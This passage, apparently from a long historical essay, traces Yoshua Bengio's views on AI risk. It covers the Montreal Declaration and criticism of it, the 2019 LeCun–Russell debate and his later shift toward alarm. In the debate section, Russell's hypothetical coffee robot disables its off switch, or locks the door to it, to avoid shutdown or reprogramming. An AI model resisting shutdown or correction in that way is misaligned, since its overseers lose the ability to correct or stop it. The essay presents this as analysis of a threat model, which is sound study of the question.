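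If an algorithm has a 1% chance of a misuse that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. The misuse endangers public safety, but 1% is not a high probability, so clause 8.2's advice to restrict does not apply. An algorithm with a 90% chance of a misuse that kills 100 people meets both conditions, even though its expected toll is only 90 deaths.

The problem grows as more algorithms are published. If laboratories publish 100 algorithms that each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Clause 8.2 would not have recommended withholding any of them. The Asilomar principle, which ties precautions to expected impact, would have justified far more caution.

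Still, there are reasons to require a high probability. People can imagine a catastrophic misuse of almost any research, and the probabilities are mostly guesses, so under a rule based on expected deaths, one speculative estimate could close a whole field. Secrecy also leaves only its owner in control of a powerful algorithm, which adds to the concentration of power that other clauses oppose. A full calculation would also have to include the lives that the medicines save.

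A cautious laboratory could still find support in the text for withholding the algorithm. Clause 8.2 describes one case where restriction is prudent and does not rule out others, and the general principle of prudence requires developers to anticipate harm "as far as possible". Clause 5.5, which covers code used by public authorities, exempts algorithms that present "a high risk of serious danger if misused", and "risk" can cover severity as well as probability. But the laboratory would be relying on general wording, because the most specific clause does not support this. Bengio returned to both open access and small probabilities in later years.

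### Criticism and replies

*Responsible AI* (2024), an article by a legal scholar in the McGill Law Journal, compares such voluntary principles with the rules of regulated professions. Engineers and lawyers also have broadly worded codes, but officials license members of both professions, investigate complaints and impose penalties. Organisations that sign the Declaration are not subject to similar oversight.

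Dilhac acknowledged to the House of Commons ethics committee that the Declaration was not binding, but said it was meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He compared it with the Helsinki Declaration on medical ethics. Research ethics committees and medical journals hold scientists to the Helsinki principles, but no equivalent bodies oversaw AI developers in 2018.

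A related charge is ethics washing, the use of ethical commitments to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. The Declaration was not presented as a substitute for law. Every workshop discussion group put legal provisions among its three priorities, and the recommendations published with the principles included audits and certification of AI systems. Bengio also rejected self-regulation. A company could still sign the Declaration and do nothing to follow it.

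Some critics thought the project took too much for granted. Jonathan Roberge and colleagues, whom the McGill article cites, argued that the Declaration defined the problems in advance and mentioned dangers mainly to "signify a vague sense of awareness", which neutralised criticism. Workshop participants had raised a similar objection, asking whether drawing up principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. Dilhac and Abrassart replied that such distrust had historical grounds, but that deploring a technology would neither stop it nor change its direction. Their reply assumes that AI will be built in any case. Even so, the Declaration forbids some uses outright, including oppressive surveillance that imposes a way of life (clause 2.2).

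Industry's presence among the writers is harder to defend. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles". Yet Joelle Pineau, who helped write both the first draft and the final text, directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal as well as teaching at McGill. The credits disclose her post at Facebook, but they list Bengio only as a professor and as scientific director of Mila and IVADO, a Montreal data-science institute, although he had co-founded Element AI two years earlier. Nearly all the other writers held academic posts, many in philosophy, law or public health, and the clauses on monopolies and public access to code hardly favour large technology companies. But readers could not have learned from the credits that Bengio had a commercial interest.

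Bengio wrote in The Conversation that the Declaration rested on "vast consensus" and that the process had included "all forms of expertise". The McGill article contradicts the second claim, noting that the drafting team had no specialists in race, disability or media studies, or in the social study of science and technology. Its author also objected that the public record did not show who took part, what information they received or how freely they could dissent. That objection is slightly overstated, because Dilhac and Abrassart published a breakdown of participants by sex, age, education and occupation, and reported several of the participants' objections. But the 500 participants chose to attend, and many were experts or interested parties, so they were not a representative sample of the public. They also started from values that nine academics had selected.

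The same author complained that the Declaration treated harms as future possibilities when algorithms were already harming people, for instance in decisions about borders and welfare benefits. The scenarios set in 2025 did not address this concern with existing systems, and they were also too near to bring out the risks of human-level AI. The article also connects the phrase "all sentient beings" with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The phrase probably refers to animals instead, since moral philosophers commonly call them "sentient" and nothing else in the Declaration suggests a concern with humanity's long-term survival.

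### Influence and revision

By January 2026, 306 organisations had signed the declaration, according to Déclaration de Montréal's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*. They include Quebec's professional order of physiotherapists, a Tanzanian research society and a network in Indonesia that defends free expression.

Signing takes little effort, so the number of signatories doesn't show whether anyone changed their conduct. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 signatories and interviewed about ten to find out what signing had meant in practice. One respondent described an ethicist who supervised a project from design to release and took on responsibility for the engineers' work. The respondent also said that ethicists were regulating new technologies for longer and longer, because this was cheaper and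 more flexible for organisations than law. Bretel concluded that organisations were still working out the ethical and legal problems they faced. Many had signed the Declaration as a general ethics charter, despite having little to do with computing.

The signatories who answered were probably among the most committed. Dilhac was one of Bretel's supervisors, and the work took place at Mila, so the study was not independent of the project it assessed. The study gives examples of good intentions but little evidence that the Declaration changed how anyone built AI.

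The McGill article calls the Declaration a touchstone for advocates of responsible AI in Montreal and beyond, but a literature search for the article found only six published papers about it, none by a legal scholar.

The clearest official support came from Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, whose office promoted the Declaration and relied on it. At the launch he predicted that a new international observatory on the social effects of AI would base its work on the Declaration's principles. His support was not independent, because he spoke for the agency that had backed the project from the start. The Declaration's website lists UNESCO's 2020 public consultation on AI and a 2021 report on AI in finance, published by Quebec's financial regulator, among its "initiatives linked to the Declaration", but this listing does not show that the Declaration changed either of them.

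In December 2025 Quebec set out principles for the use of AI by public bodies (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2025). Many governments and institutions had issued similar principles by then, so the shared subject is only weak evidence that Quebec drew on the Declaration. At the federal level, Dilhac's invitation to testify shows that members of parliament took an interest, but not that the Declaration shaped Canadian law.

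The writers had called the Declaration "an open guidance document", to be revised as the technology changed. Bretel saw no need for new concepts even after generative AI arrived, but he accepted that the recommendations might have to change. In July 2026 the official website still carried the ten principles of 2018. Its English text repeats the clause on oppressive surveillance and omits a clause forbidding public institutions to promote a particular idea of the good life, apparently because of a copying error. Nobody had added a clause on extinction or loss of control, although Bengio had by then been warning about both for three years.

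## Existential risk acknowledged but placed far off, 2018 to 2022

Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* appeared in November 2018, a few weeks before the launch of the Montreal Declaration. In it Bengio discussed human-level AI and its dangers, which the Declaration leaves out. When Ford asked for his best guess at when human-level AI would arrive, Bengio refused to give a date. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, adding only that it would not happen in the next few years.

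He was more definite about the obstacles, saying that machines learned the statistics of their data but had little grasp of cause and effect. His example was that a person who has never had a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do, whereas machines struggled with situations unlike those in their training data. Deep learning had so far done best at tasks that rely on fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1. He expected researchers to close the gap with humans by extending neural networks to slow, deliberate reasoning, or System 2.

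Bengio worried that this gap would lead people to trust machines too much. AI had no understanding of right and wrong, so he thought it immoral to let it decide whom to kill or whether a prisoner should go free. Ford objected that human judgement is poor too, and that a security robot could risk being shot before it fired. Bengio agreed that machines might do better one day, but said he would still prefer an imperfect human judge to a machine that did not understand what it was doing.

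That argument applies to machines that are less capable than people. A superhuman system might understand human morality very well and still pursue other goals. In the same interview, Bengio dismissed takeover scenarios as science fiction, but he came close to the underlying problem when he said it was not always clear that the objectives companies implemented matched the well-being of the population.

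In March 2019 Bengio told The New York Times that the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine with human emotions turns on its creator, was "ridiculous". He said that machines have no egos and are not slaves who want to be freed, and that people who fear a revolt are projecting their own psychology onto them. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to hate us, but it does not address value misalignment, which does not depend on machines having emotions.

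### Russell's book

Stuart Russell made that worry the subject of *Human Compatible*, published on 8 October 2019. Researchers normally build AI to pursue a fixed objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable machine may sacrifice it. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication and endorsed it. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), an announcement from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes Bengio on machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend", and he called the book "essential reading if you care about our future". Blurbs are meant to praise a book, but this one shows that he understood the argument and was willing to recommend it in public.

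In 2023 Bengio recalled that the book had made him more aware of a possible existential risk. He had understood Russell's argument that human-level AI could be dangerous, he wrote, but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. At the time he still believed that AI research was on a good course, given some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. He therefore kept trying to give deep learning System 2 abilities, the lack of which he saw as a main obstacle to human-level AI. Continuing this work was compatible with accepting Russell's argument if the danger was remote, so his position depended heavily on his view of timing.

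### The coffee robot

In late September 2019 LeCun shared on Facebook "Don't Fear the Terminator", a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell, Bengio and others joined the discussion in the comments, which a reader preserved on LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

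Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate goals. One commenter, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist being shut down, because it could not make money while switched off, and it would seek power, because power would help it make more money.

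Russell reduced this to a toy problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a way to prevent that. (In Russell's version it can press a button that switches off the human.) Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that there is a 1% chance of the human switching the robot off before it delivers. The robot compares two plans:

- If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
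- If it disables the switch at no cost, the expected value is 1.

A robot that maximises expected value disables the switch, even if nobody has programmed it with hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. This holds for any probability *p* above zero, not just 1%, because leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − *p*, which is less than 1.

The robot's choice does depend on how much effort interfering takes. If disabling the switch used up effort worth 0.02, that plan would be worth only 0.98 and the robot would leave the switch alone. Zador similarly argued that attacking humans would rarely be the best plan because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself harmlessly, for instance with a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador's objection also weakens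 as machines become more capable, since interfering becomes easier and less risky for them.

LeCun mainly replied that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective. In the example, they could subtract 10 points for disabling the switch. The plan would then be worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot would accept the 1% risk. LeCun wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would omit such terms from a superintelligent machine, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. If the machine behaved badly in unexpected ways, designers could add more terms. As a last resort, he suggested building a second machine solely to neutralise the rogue one. He thought the second machine would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

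Russell responded that people give machines the wrong objectives "all the time", and cited social media systems that maximise clicks. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it. If the coffee robot loses 10 points for disabling the switch, for example, it might lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and the designers would have to think of that too. Russell's alternative was a machine that leaves things alone when it does not know how people value them. Such a robot would have a reason not to lock the door, because its owner might object.

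LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and was fortunate to be able to reset it. LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction, like those societies constantly make through laws and incentives. He agreed that designers cannot predict every consequence and must be able to update objectives.

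LeCun and Russell therefore disagreed about whether people could still correct a very powerful system once they noticed the mistake. Facebook's software did not resist the change, but Russell's coffee robot would have the same reason to prevent reprogramming as to prevent a shutdown, because a robot reprogrammed to make tea would not bring coffee. LeCun's safeguards would have to work before the machine could defend its objective, and Russell's example does not show that they would fail.

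LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each system in advance to carry out a task and it could not depart from that task. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, those in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". His description of AI was reasonable in 2019, but less than four years later Bengio cited AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent pursuing goals on the internet, as a reason for alarm.

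### Bengio's position in the debate

Bengio began as a moderator, asking LeCun to answer Russell and then summarising both sides. He thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle value misalignment. "I'm afraid that it's not clear we can for sure," he wrote, though he thought it reasonable to expect that people would be able to in future.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to take "such an existential risk". Bengio chose the 99.9% figure as an illustration. If the remaining 0.1% meant extinction, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 7.7 billion people then alive would be 7.7 million, not counting future generations. Bengio did not say which attitude he shared.

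On the technical question, Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have more control over machines than over each other, because they can design a machine's objective directly. He hoped machines could learn values, which might handle unforeseen situations better than fixed rules. But he found it hard "to completely deny" that AI systems might one day surpass human intellect in ways that defeated attempts to give them safe objectives. He wrote that this was probably not near, but that it called for more research on value alignment and possibly for public policy.

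LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI to set the objectives, and compared it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one part generates outputs such as images and the discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio, who had helped develop the method, replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output that satisfies it. By analogy, an AI trained to satisfy an imperfect judge of morality could learn what the judge rewards instead of what is right. Bengio concluded that teaching machines moral objectives involved many "unknown unknowns", and said he liked Russell's approach of making the machines uncertain and cautious.

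Earlier in the thread, just after summarising the two sides, he had raised a danger he thought the others had neglected. Even if researchers solved value misalignment, he asked, how could anyone guarantee that nobody would act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and "unleash dangerous AIs in the world"? A technical solution offers no protection against people who don't use it. He added that this was worrying even without superintelligent AI.

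He also linked the problem to his older concern about concentrated power. He wrote that companies and powerful individuals can also be misaligned with the common good, as when firms lie to sell cigarettes or oil. AI could make matters worse by giving them more power, because smarter agents find it easier to exploit gaps in the rules and their mistakes do more damage, "potentially threatening the whole of society". This challenges LeCun more seriously than the coffee robot does, because LeCun relied on people correcting mistakes as they appeared, and here they would have little time to react. Bengio wanted to prevent any person, company or AI from gaining too much power, and proposed financial penalties for companies that hurt the common good without breaking a specific law.

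He still rejected the Terminator imagery in the media and told another commenter that machines of this kind were "not for tomorrow", but he also wrote that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". A year earlier, he had suggested to Ford that such fears might distract from more pressing problems. Russell's book probably explains some of the difference. The setting may also explain some of it, since Ford had asked about the warnings of Musk and Hawking, while on Facebook Bengio was discussing a precise argument with colleagues.

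### Responsible AI, 2020 to 2022

Bengio's public work in the next three years was mostly about near-term harms. He led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that Canada, France and other governments launched in 2020. In 2023 he described this post and the Montreal Declaration as results of his discussions with social scientists about ethical and legal guardrails. He did not connect the post with existential risk. His February 2022 interview on Armilla AI's podcast *People & AI* was also about ethical AI.

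Dated remarks by Bengio on existential risk are scarce for these years, so the best evidence of his view in 2022 comes from shortly afterwards. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In a statement of 5 April, quoted in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023), he said that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. This is also a recollection, but from only a year later. It suggests that he saw no need for a pause in the spring of 2022, though he could still have taken the long-term risk seriously.

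Bengio's research also suggests that he thought existential risk was far off. By 2023 he had spent over two years on a new method of training large neural networks that might give them System 2 abilities. Someone who expected human-level AI soon and thought it might be uncontrollable would have had good reason to hesitate over that project.

### His later account, tested

In 2023 Bengio gave several reasons for his earlier lack of alarm. Human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He had expected society to gain large benefits well before human-level AI arrived. He had also imagined that it would work quite differently from current methods, which made safety mechanisms for it seem hard to design.

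In his other account from that year, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he gave a different horizon, writing that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. Neither account's earlier estimate includes the ten years he had mentioned as a possibility in 2017 and again in June 2019, when Takahashi asked him about timing in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*. "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years," he told Takahashi, and insisted that nobody knew.

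| Date of statement | Horizon |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Perhaps ten years, perhaps a hundred |
| 2018, to Ford | No date, but not in the next few years |
| June 2019, to Takahashi | Ten years or 100; nobody knows |
| 2023, recalling his earlier view | "Decades to centuries" in one text, 20 to 100 years in another |
| 2023, his new view | 5 to 20 years |

Bengio's memories can be partly reconciled with his earlier statements, because in 2017 and 2019 he was illustrating how little anyone knew, and he may privately have thought ten years unlikely. But his memories make him sound more certain that human-level AI was distant than he did at the time. The larger change since the 2019 interview was at the far end of his range, which fell from 100 years to 20, while the near end moved only from ten years to five. He attached 90% confidence to the new range in one text and 95% in the other, so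 he had almost ruled out a long wait.

His memory of how he regarded safety research is less reliable. In the FAQ, he responds to the objection that preparing for unknown superhuman AI is a waste of time, because nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. "I used to think exactly like this," he answered. But in 2019 he called for more research on value alignment, and by then his laboratory had held a grant for AI safety work for two years. He did not treat the work as a waste of time, though he may well have thought it difficult.

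Bengio also wrote in 2023 that it had "never even crossed my mind" that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be in everyone's hands. This fits what he told The New York Times in 2019 about the use of algebra to aim missiles: "You can't blame the inventor of algebra for war." But the Montreal Declaration, which he helped write, makes an exception to openness for research that is likely to be misused, so he had considered the question by 2018, at least in principle.

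By October 2026 his account had become harsher. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He had told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would find solutions in time. Such reasoning explains why he could endorse Russell's book and change so little, but no public statement from 2019 can confirm a private motive. He was also trying to persuade employees of AI companies to quit, and admitting that he had once made the same mistake helped his case. His recollection that he thought the risks were remote fits well with what he said in 2019. The claim that he minimised his colleagues' arguments fits the Ford interview better than the Facebook debate, where he took Russell's argument seriously and pressed LeCun to answer it.

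### Since 2023

Since 2023 Bengio has treated the danger as close enough to require action now. He argued in the FAQ that access to superhuman AI should be limited unless it is demonstrably safe, and that it would be safest for international organisations to develop the most powerful systems. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that makes honest predictions and, as Fortune (2026) put it, has "no agenda at all". That October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quoted him as saying that catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable". He had attributed a similar attitude to Russell in 2019. In his essay of 8 October 2026 he called on employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous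 race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to release. He also wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that remains under human control.
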